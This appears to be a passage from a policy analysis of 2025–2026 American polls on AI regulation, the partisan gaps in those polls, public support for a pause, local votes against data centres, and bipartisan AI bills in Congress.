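| YouGov, May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 77 | 68 | +9 |
| YouGov, July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 68 | 56 | +12 |
| AP-NORC, in Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76 | 54 | +22 |
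| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | +22 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | +24 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53 | 29 | +24 |

Small gaps in these polls may be chance. The margin of error for a gap is larger than for either party alone:

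margin for the gap = √(Democrats' margin² + Republicans' margin²)

For Annenberg's summer question about regulation, the margin of error on the gap between the parties is √(4.0² + 5.5²), or about 7 points. A gap of +22 is therefore real, but the +5 on the country's future could be chance. Vanderbilt's −5 could also be chance, because its sample was smaller.

Most Republicans gave the worried or pro-regulation answer to every question in the poll about risk, speed or rules, except the one about "very serious" risks. Concern is therefore still cross-partisan, but Republican leaders can ignore a majority of 54 percent of their party much more easily than one of 84 percent.

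### Why the gaps differ so much

Vanderbilt and Annenberg polled in the same weeks of February 2026 and found party gaps of −5 and +24, so events can't explain the difference. Vanderbilt asked whether to regulate AI, whereas Annenberg asked whether "the government", then led by Trump, had done too little. A Republican who wants rules and trusts Trump can reasonably answer that the government has done about the right amount.

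The rest of Annenberg's figures support this explanation. In the summer, 31 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats said the government had done about the right amount, while 9 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats said it had done too much. So nearly all of the gap between the parties came from Republicans who were satisfied with what the government had done, rather than from Republicans who wanted less regulation.

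Republicans also supported particular rules despite Republican opposition in Washington. The Maryland survey began shortly after the White House had published a plan opposing regulation of AI, and Republicans were at least as keen as Democrats on all five domestic proposals it tested. One proposal was government testing. Another, letting the government audit AI programs already in use, was favoured by 82 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats. Republican support was also higher by 1 percentage point for making companies disclose how they trained such programs, 2 points for labelling deepfakes (realistic fake videos, pictures or recordings) and 5 points for banning deepfakes from campaign advertisements. However, many of the Republicans may not have heard of the White House plan.

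How pollsters group the answers can also hide or reveal a gap between the parties. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's figure combines everyone who called AI somewhat, mostly or very risky, and on that measure the parties agree. YouGov's September figure counts only people who thought the risks very serious, and nearly twice as many Democrats as Republicans said so. Republicans may agree that AI is risky but be less alarmed about it, which would explain both results. YouGov's figure is probably more useful to campaigners, since people who think a risk is only somewhat serious are less likely to change their vote or join a march.

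The gap between parties is also limited when nearly everybody agrees. If 90 percent of people give the same answer and the two parties are the same size, the gap can't exceed 20 points, and it reaches 20 only if every member of one party gives that answer.

Democrats and Republicans differ widely about AI on issues where they already disagreed. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a gap of 21 points. Democrats were also more likely to expect harm to privacy and to children's safety online, but by only 9 points in each case. In the spring, 57 percent of each party expected AI to help medical research. Fox News found that six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone, which resembles the parties' disagreement over foreign policy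 generally.

AP-NORC found the same pattern in what people wanted the government to prioritise. Similar shares of each party wanted it to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. But Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans attached more importance to economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. These figures come from the same survey that found 52 percent more concerned than excited.

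Democrats and Republicans both want the government to protect workers, but 66 percent of Democrats in Annenberg's survey expected AI to be bad for employment, compared with 50 percent of Republicans.

### Is the gap still growing?

In the three polls about speed, the gap seems to have grown from +9 in May 2026 to +12 in July and +22 in September. The Republican figure fell from 68 to 56 and then 54 percent. Most of that fall had happened by July, before Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September.

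Part of that earlier fall may not be real. The three answers (too fast, about right and too slow) accounted for everyone YouGov polled in May but only 89 percent in July, when the other 11 percent probably said they weren't sure. The share of Democrats who thought AI was moving too fast fell by nine points too. The September figure comes from a different organisation, which may have found and counted partisans differently.

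Annenberg's results are better evidence because it asked mostly the same people the same question both times. The gap was +24 in the spring and +22 in the summer, a change well within the margin of error. A large party gap in views of what the government had done therefore existed by early 2026 and did not clearly grow over the next four months.

Republican opinion can still move quickly in the other direction. In the four months between those two surveys, opposition to building new data centres nearby rose from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats. A data centre is a large local building that uses a lot of electricity, so people can oppose one without fearing AI. Still, this was the biggest change Annenberg measured, and it happened under a president who wanted AI development to go faster.

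### Confidence in the government and in AI companies

Voters' trust in the people who oversee and build AI has changed much more than their worry about it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026 with one from 2024. The table shows the percentages who had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

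| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 2024 | 62 | 54 | 70 | −16 |
| The government | 2026 | 67 | 74 | 61 | +13 |
| Companies | 2024 | 59 | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| Companies | 2026 | 59 | 65 | 53 | +12 |

The gap between the parties in confidence in the government swung by 29 points in two years. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Trump during the second, so voters were probably judging whoever was in office. But Democrats lost more than twice as much confidence as Republicans gained, and most Republicans still lacked confidence in their own party's government.

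People who lack confidence in the government to regulate AI may still support regulation. Democrats have the least confidence in the government but are also the most likely to say it has done too little. They seem to want stricter rules even though they doubt the government will write good ones.

Other polls suggest the same about Republicans. Two-thirds of the 2,064 adults in a May 2026 survey by CBS News (2026) and YouGov doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately. Most Democrats and independents shared these doubts, but Republicans were divided. National totals can hide such changes. In Fox News polling, confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI slipped only from 39 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

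Overall distrust of the companies stayed at 59 percent while a 12-point gap opened between the parties. A change of president doesn't explain this gap so easily, because the companies' ownership did not change. Perhaps voters came to associate the companies with Trump, who has championed the industry. The Axios Harris poll, which ranks well-known companies by reputation, fits this idea. OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

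Anthropic, which Axios Harris included for the first time in 2026, had a gap of only one point. Earlier that year, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not allow them to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The small gap is also consistent with voters judging AI companies by their relations with the president, but one company is weak evidence. Only 6 percent of adults told Pew they used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, compared with 44 percent for ChatGPT, and many people in the Axios Harris poll may therefore have known little about the company.

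The Washington Times also claims that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. This is hard to reconcile with the poll's finding that 35 percent of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the previous year. Among Republicans, the figure was 44 percent.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Voters do not clearly favor either party on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in April, 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent chose the Republicans, and 13 percent of Republicans chose the Democrats (Fox News, 2026). The two polls probably differ mainly because AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer, and most people pick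 their usual party when they have to choose.

Voters divide further by party when a question names politicians. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said better, a gap of +65. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that this was the smallest gap of the eight, and that those for immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. AI was also the issue on which the most people said Harris and Trump would have been about the same. In the same survey, the gap over whether the government had done too little was +24, less than half the gap on AI regulation when the question named Harris and Trump.

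### Sponsors, panels and questions that cost nothing

Campaign groups pay for some of the AI polls that people quote, and can choose questions likely to help their cause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, asked Americans when companies should develop AI with the abilities of a human expert. It classified people as "not bought in" if they answered never, or only after developers had confirmed they could control it and make it safe. Just under one in ten wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

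This grouping makes opposition look more uniform than it is, because it puts people who would gladly have expert-level AI once it is safe in the same category as people who never want it. The survey also found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to do humanity significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". People would naturally expect a dangerous technology to go badly without proper safeguards, so this finding is weak evidence of how likely they think harm really is.

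Sponsorship is more likely to bias a poll's questions than its sample. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates stronger AI regulation and often commissions polls, publishes its results by party. In its June 2026 poll, 83 percent of Republicans and 7 percent of Democrats had a favourable view of Trump, about what an ordinary sample of Americans would show (AIPI, 2026). Fox News addresses bias by having a Democratic firm and a Republican firm run its polls together.

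The University of Maryland's survey (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) taught people about AI before asking what they wanted. The questionnaire described AI's benefits and then its risks, including the fear that criminals or other bad actors could use it to take down energy grids. Experts from both sides had checked the material. Majorities of 59 to 69 percent found the arguments against testing and auditing AI convincing, while 77 to 84 percent found the arguments in favour convincing. This method is a good way to learn what people would think after considering the subject, but a worse guide to what they think now, and the briefing may partly explain the high support on both sides.

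Pollsters also differ in how they find people. Pew recruits its panel by choosing home addresses at random, and AP-NORC and Annenberg use panels recruited in similar ways. Maryland drew its sample from online panels that anyone can join, as YouGov does, and weighted the answers to match the population. Volunteers may differ from other people in ways that weighting doesn't correct. Recruitment doesn't explain the pattern of party gaps, though, because both kinds of panel have produced small and large ones. Pew's gap was +1 in June 2025 and Annenberg's was +22 a year later, while Maryland's was −3 and YouGov's was +24.

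The polls differ on age. In YouGov's May poll, 79 percent of people aged 65 and over and 64 percent of those under 30 thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people 60 or older. Opinion may have changed over the summer, but the difference is a reason to be careful with figures for any small group.

None of the questions in the long table includes a trade-off, so a person can say that AI is moving too fast without accepting a slower economy, a worse chatbot or a higher tax bill. Trade-offs could change the party gap a great deal if Republicans and Democrats care about different ones. The few poll questions that do include a trade-off need separate treatment. In one from Fox News, eight in ten voters preferred careful development even when the alternative was staying ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025).

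### Left and right in other countries

American voters could be unusual because their parties disagree about so much. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. Average support was above the midpoint in every country, and people on the left and right did not differ significantly after adjustment for country, age, education and other characteristics. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation.

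Lundgren and Tallberg then showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. Proposals that prioritized safety beat those that prioritized innovation by 12 percentage points. Left-wing and right-wing respondents again had similar preferences.

These results combine all seven countries, so a division within one of them might not show. Left and right are also not the same as parties. German Green voters, for example, favour moderating what AI systems produce more than others do. The question about whether AI requires regulation resembles Vanderbilt's, on which Americans of both parties also agreed. It is harder to say whether British or German voters would divide over their own government's record on AI, as Americans do, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask them to judge it.

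## Whether the agreement extends to slowing or stopping AI

People can answer most of the questions in these polls without weighing trade-offs. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want safety tests rather than a pause. Someone who wants a pause may change their mind if it would let China get ahead, and even someone who would still support it may vote based on the cost of living instead.

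### Safeguards, proof of control and bans

In June 2026, AIPI asked likely voters about several limits on AI, and *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) gives the results by party. The table adds a question about priorities from *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, and one about working with other countries from Fox News's May poll, reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

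| Position | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch | AIPI, in Cawley | 88 | 83 | +5 |
| Congress should address loss of control | AIPI, in Cawley | 87 | 82 | +5 |
| Don't build it until people can control it | AIPI, in Cawley | 84 | 83 | +1 |
| Safety tests before release should be mandatory | AIPI, in Cawley | 72 | 72 | 0 |
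| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80 | 73 | +7 |
| The US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries | Fox News, in Balara | about 60 | about 40 | about +20 |

Requiring proof of control is the closest of these to a pause. If nobody can yet show how to control a superintelligence, a rule that requires this before one is built would stop its development. But a voter who expects companies to solve the problem by next year can support the rule as readily as one who expects it to take fifty years. Their agreement would end if the wait turned out to be long, or if they disagreed about who should judge whether a system was under control.

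An outright ban is much less popular when people can choose something milder. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports how voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 to 21. Such a ban resembles the halt that the 2023 open letter asked for.

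The comparison slightly favored the standards option, which was described as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the ban option only barred more powerful systems. Some people who chose standards might also accept a ban if they thought standards would fail. Still, a politician can look tough on AI without supporting a pause, and most voters will prefer that position.

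People are more willing to rule out superintelligence specifically. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm. In late September, 58 percent opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Opposition that large must extend beyond one party, but the total doesn't show how evenly it is spread. The result also doesn't show support for the Sanders and Casar bill, which defines superintelligence more broadly.

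Slowing AI development seems to have majority support in both parties. More than 60 percent of Democrats and of Republicans agreed in an Ipsos poll that the government should regulate AI and that development should slow, according to TokenFeed. A smaller share of Republicans, 54 percent, told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too quickly, though people who want it to slow down presumably think so. The difference may come from the wording, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them.

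### When slowing down means falling behind

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned in late September 2026 that AI might threaten human survival. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 86 percent in the same poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. Gallup had also found in 2025 that Americans preferred to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development. But people who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see slower development as a drawback.

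*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind another country to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping ahead of other countries, including China.

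People can think AI could destroy humanity and still oppose slowing it down, partly because "a real possibility" could mean one chance in two or one in a hundred. In a May and June poll for the magazine The Argument, only 27 percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Many of Politico's 63 percent probably think extinction is possible but unlikely. They may also doubt that an American slowdown would help, since a dangerous system built in China could kill Americans too. A person who believes this can be very frightened of AI and still want the United States to build it first.

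Other polls suggest that the fear of China is weaker. Fox News found that majorities of every group it examined, including Republicans, favoured careful development over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed. In 2024, TIME reported an AIPI poll in which large majorities of both parties were sceptical of racing China without limits. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, far fewer than wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

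These results can be reconciled with Politico's. Fox News did not tell people that a careful approach would mean losing the US lead in AI, so they could choose caution while assuming the country would stay ahead. AP-NORC let people call both goals important. Politico's respondents disagreed when they had to consider losing the lead. Opponents of a pause have good reason to frame the question as Politico did.

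### Working with other countries

A pause would not put the United States behind China if China paused too, but a joint pause would require an international agreement. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently, and independents were evenly split. Age made less difference than party, with voters over 65 favouring coordination by nine points and those under 30 divided.

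A Republican who opposes slowing down alone, because China would get ahead, and also opposes coordinating with other countries can't support a pause, however worried they are about AI. The polls don't show how many Republicans hold both views. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 54 percent of Republicans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. If the same people had answered both polls, the share who wanted both to lead and to act alone could be between 14 percent (60 + 54 − 100) and 54 percent. A share near 14 percent would be only a small problem for campaigners.

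Responses to the Fox News question may also exaggerate Republican resistance to a pause treaty. The question was about regulation in general, which could have made respondents think of the European Union's rules for American companies. Republicans might see a treaty that bound China more as a concession from a rival. Most Republicans in the University of Maryland survey favoured a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, and support for the Freeze depended on binding the Soviet Union on equal terms.

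This offers campaigners only limited reassurance. A country gives up less by banning one type of weapon than by pausing a technology that many people expect to decide which country is richest and strongest. A treaty would also need the support of Republican senators, whose voters already lean towards the US acting alone, even before anyone has campaigned against a particular agreement. Reagan's success with the INF Treaty suggests that a Republican president would have the best chance of winning those senators over.

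### Different reasons for the same worry

People who tell pollsters they are worried about AI may be worried about different things. The Democrats' extra worries are mostly about the environment and jobs, while Republicans are more concerned about losing to China. In May, Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reported that only 13 percent of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted strict regulations or broad principles for companies. But Trump's voters were split on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and one of their worries was a threat from China. Someone who fears Chinese AI might want American companies to develop AI faster.

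People in both parties worry about job losses, but a pause in AI development might not prevent them. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who imagined "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" taking over his route. A halt to training more powerful general-purpose systems would not necessarily keep self-driving trucks off the road, because companies could keep improving narrower systems and finding uses for existing models. A rule requiring a driver in every truck might help Theusch more.

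Similarly, making AI companies liable for harm to children appeals to voters in both parties, but neither liability nor age limits would stop anyone from training a larger model. People who worry about data centres' electricity use or pollution could settle for cleaner power. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects rose over the year to September, so this part of the coalition may be growing.

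Resentment of AI companies may unite Democrats and Republicans more easily than resentment of corporations in general. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which voters from both parties agreed that the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, though few people would side with billionaires against the public when asked that way. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,265 people in December 2025 whether things in America were rigged for the elite, with big corporations and the wealthy playing by their own rules. Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 88 percent agreed, compared with 41 percent of Trump's. A Republican can resent technology companies without thinking that the whole economy is unfair, so a campaign against corporations in general would probably lose some of the Republicans whom a campaign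 against AI companies would attract.

A pause best addresses the worry about losing control of AI, because it would give researchers time to learn how to control AI. Both parties share this worry almost equally, but it may not be people's greatest fear. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of its poll that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. A government can try to prevent such misuse without a pause by restricting who gets access to a system.

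Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About one in ten thought nobody should regulate it. Only 35 percent chose Congress or the president, the two that could impose a national pause or make an agreement with China.

People who share a worry about AI are therefore most likely to agree on a remedy when it is modest. Almost all of them, whatever their reasons, could see some benefit in safety tests and off switches. A pause appeals most to people who fear losing control of AI and would accept either an American halt or an agreement with other countries. No poll has measured how many of these people are Republicans.

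### How much AI weighs in a vote

AI ranks low when people compare it with other issues. In October 2026, AP-NORC found that 35 percent of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 84 percent for the cost of living, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran, as EconoTimes reports. People could name several issues, which makes AI look like a higher priority than it is. When The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters allowed only two, 6 percent named AI.

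AI also came last of 13 issues in the September poll of 1,502 registered voters that Gold describes. The sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. He would presumably have liked AI to rank higher, so sponsor bias is unlikely to explain the result.

Jain's figures suggest that even people who expect the worst do not vote on AI. In that poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 25 percent thought so without naming AI as a top issue. The difference is the share who did both:

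27 − 25 = 2 percent of all voters

So only about 2 in 27 of those who thought extinction likely, or 7 percent, put AI in their top two. Among everyone else it was about 4 in 73, or 5 percent. Rounding could change these figures a little, but expecting extinction seems to make almost no difference to how much AI affects a person's vote. Perhaps these people think no politician can prevent it, or gave a dramatic answer to a question they had never considered. Either way, campaigners can't assume that convincing more people of the danger will by itself win votes.

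On election day in November, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). About three in ten chose any other issue. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did.

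Data centres mattered more to voters than AI in general. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Voters could presumably name several major factors. Gallup asked a stricter question before the election and found that 30 percent considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran.

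In the exit polls, most Republicans opposed having a data centre built in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In *Trump and AI*, 73 percent of Republicans put safety first and 77 percent approved of Trump's performance as president, so at least half must have done both. Only 28 percent of Republicans thought Trump put safety first. Like the voters who supported both Reagan and the Freeze, many Republicans disagreed with their party's leader on an issue but still supported him.

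That could change by the next presidential election. *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath), a survey published by the Rainey Center, found that 81 percent of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But it is easy to say this to a pollster, and a candidate could satisfy these voters with a plan that did not slow AI down at all. More than half of them used an AI tool at least once a week, so some might dislike a plan that slowed it.

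### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). They voted against data centres in 40 of them (Williams, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, 2026). Over the whole year, voters opposed data centres in 46 of 47 measures (Scott, *Voters Reject Data Centers At The Ballot Box*, 2026). The measures included bans, limits on electricity use, zoning decisions, agreements with developers and advisory questions with no legal force (Redbud Consulting, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026).

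The best evidence about Republican areas comes from Humans First, a conservative AI safety group. It compared election results in 1,540 counties across 16 states and found that strongly Republican counties with large data-centre projects had moved 2.2 percentage points further towards the Democrats than similar counties without them. The difference shrank to 0.75 points after the group adjusted for population, race, urban or rural character and recent voting trends. Republican vote totals fell more in the counties with data centres, while Democratic totals did not clearly change, so some Republicans may have stayed at home rather than switched parties. Humans First acknowledges that its data can't show which happened or prove that data centres caused the shift.

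Forty out of 41 is still a remarkable result, and many Republicans must have contributed to it, since exit polls found most of them opposed to a local data centre. But the 41 towns were not typical of America, because people usually organise a vote on data centres where somebody wants to build one and many residents already object.

The objections were also mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, grouped data centres with petrol prices and tariffs as things that were "coming out of people's pockets". A person can vote against a data centre for any of these reasons while using ChatGPT every day and hoping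 it improves.

Local control may conflict with a pause on AI. Kremer's group wants each community to decide for itself whether to allow data centres, so it does not support a national or statewide moratorium. But some communities could approve them, and a company that one town refuses can build in another. A pause would have to apply everywhere, and the federal government would have to enforce it.

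The votes against data centres help campaigners in a way that polls can't, because the voters were willing to give up the jobs, investment and tax revenue that the industry says data centres bring. If enough places refuse, companies may have to train new systems more slowly or at greater expense, whatever the voters' reasons. But nobody asked these voters about a pause in AI. People who supported the Freeze referendums in 1982 endorsed that campaign's central demand, although they gave up nothing by doing so.

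## Politicians and campaigners who cross party lines on AI

A town can refuse a data centre on its own, but a national rule for AI companies needs someone to win votes from both parties in Congress. Congress came closest to agreeing about AI on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI while companies continued to develop it, which is nearly the opposite of an AI pause.

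### The 99–1 vote

The moratorium was part of President Trump's "big, beautiful bill" of tax and spending measures, which the House had already passed. It would have halted more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed it in the Senate. To fit the Senate's rules for budget bills, he tied it to federal money that states would lose if they enforced their own AI laws. Insurance Journal (2025) mentions only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure as the money at stake, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the wording put $42 billion of broadband funding at risk.

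Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first tried to soften the plan. The weekend before the vote, she and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for some laws on child protection and deepfakes, as Gross (2025) reports in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*. Cantwell called this a giveaway to technology companies. By Monday evening, Blackburn had dropped the deal and joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

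Senators had different reasons for supporting the amendment. Blackburn talked about her work with state legislators and parents, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Cantwell wanted to save state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, but also hoped for a national framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. Markey said Congress had refused to sell out children and local communities to enrich "Big Tech billionaires". Others thought Washington should not overrule the states.

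Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, as did 40 state attorneys general and groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors' letter. The governors probably mattered more than their number suggests, because Republican senators who might have ignored Markey could take a cue from fellow Republicans who were clearly not enemies of the president.

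Still, the senators agreed less than the result suggests. Cruz voted against his own plan once he knew he had lost, as Brodkin (2025) describes in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. The Senate then passed the whole bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Of the 52 Republicans who had voted to remove the moratorium, 50 voted for the bill. Removing it had let them please their governors without risking the rest of Trump's programme. Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, voted against the bill.

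### Joint bills

Republicans and Democrats have also written AI bills together. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked into public websites, the two senators pressed Senate leaders for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley belongs to the Republican Party's populist wing, which Tech Brew describes as increasingly at odds with the party's allies in Silicon Valley.

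In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or switch off those systems. Another bill, by two Democrats and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require companies to explain how they build and train their models.

Narrow bills like these attract sponsors from both parties more easily than broad ones. When a House subcommittee approved more than a dozen bills on online harms to children in late 2025, many of the narrower ones had support from both parties. The broader ones divided members over enforcement and whether federal law should override state law, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

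Sponsoring a bill is also a weak test of commitment if nobody expects a vote on it. House committees approved 11 AI bills in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The Speaker, a Republican, largely decides what the House votes on, so a Republican member could sponsor an AI bill that summer without having to vote against their leaders.

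### The argument over state laws returns

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats backed it. The draft would have required companies with revenue above $500 million to publish plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models. In exchange, it would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

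House Democrats' own commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry, labour and civil society groups also found reasons to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors for working together and for taking loss of control seriously, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal plan yet for the safety of advanced AI, but judged that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override.

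In July Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five cosponsors. It was still meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national ones. Trahan's revised version, from the end of the year, leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not among its sponsors, though Trahan says they are still talking. His absence may well be connected to the change on state laws, because national uniformity was a large part of what the original offered companies.

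By early December 2026 there were three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who would test models | Main government powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
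| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release, limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable change in what politicians will accept. Maloy, who represents part of Utah, said she backed the SAFE AI Act partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She also wanted outsiders to check the companies' work before their systems came into wide use, but she did not mention slowing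 AI down.

The SAFE AI Act nevertheless comes closest to a pause. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, could limit how quickly companies' models improve, or what companies put into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, these powers would begin in July 2028, with about six months of Trump's term left. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately.

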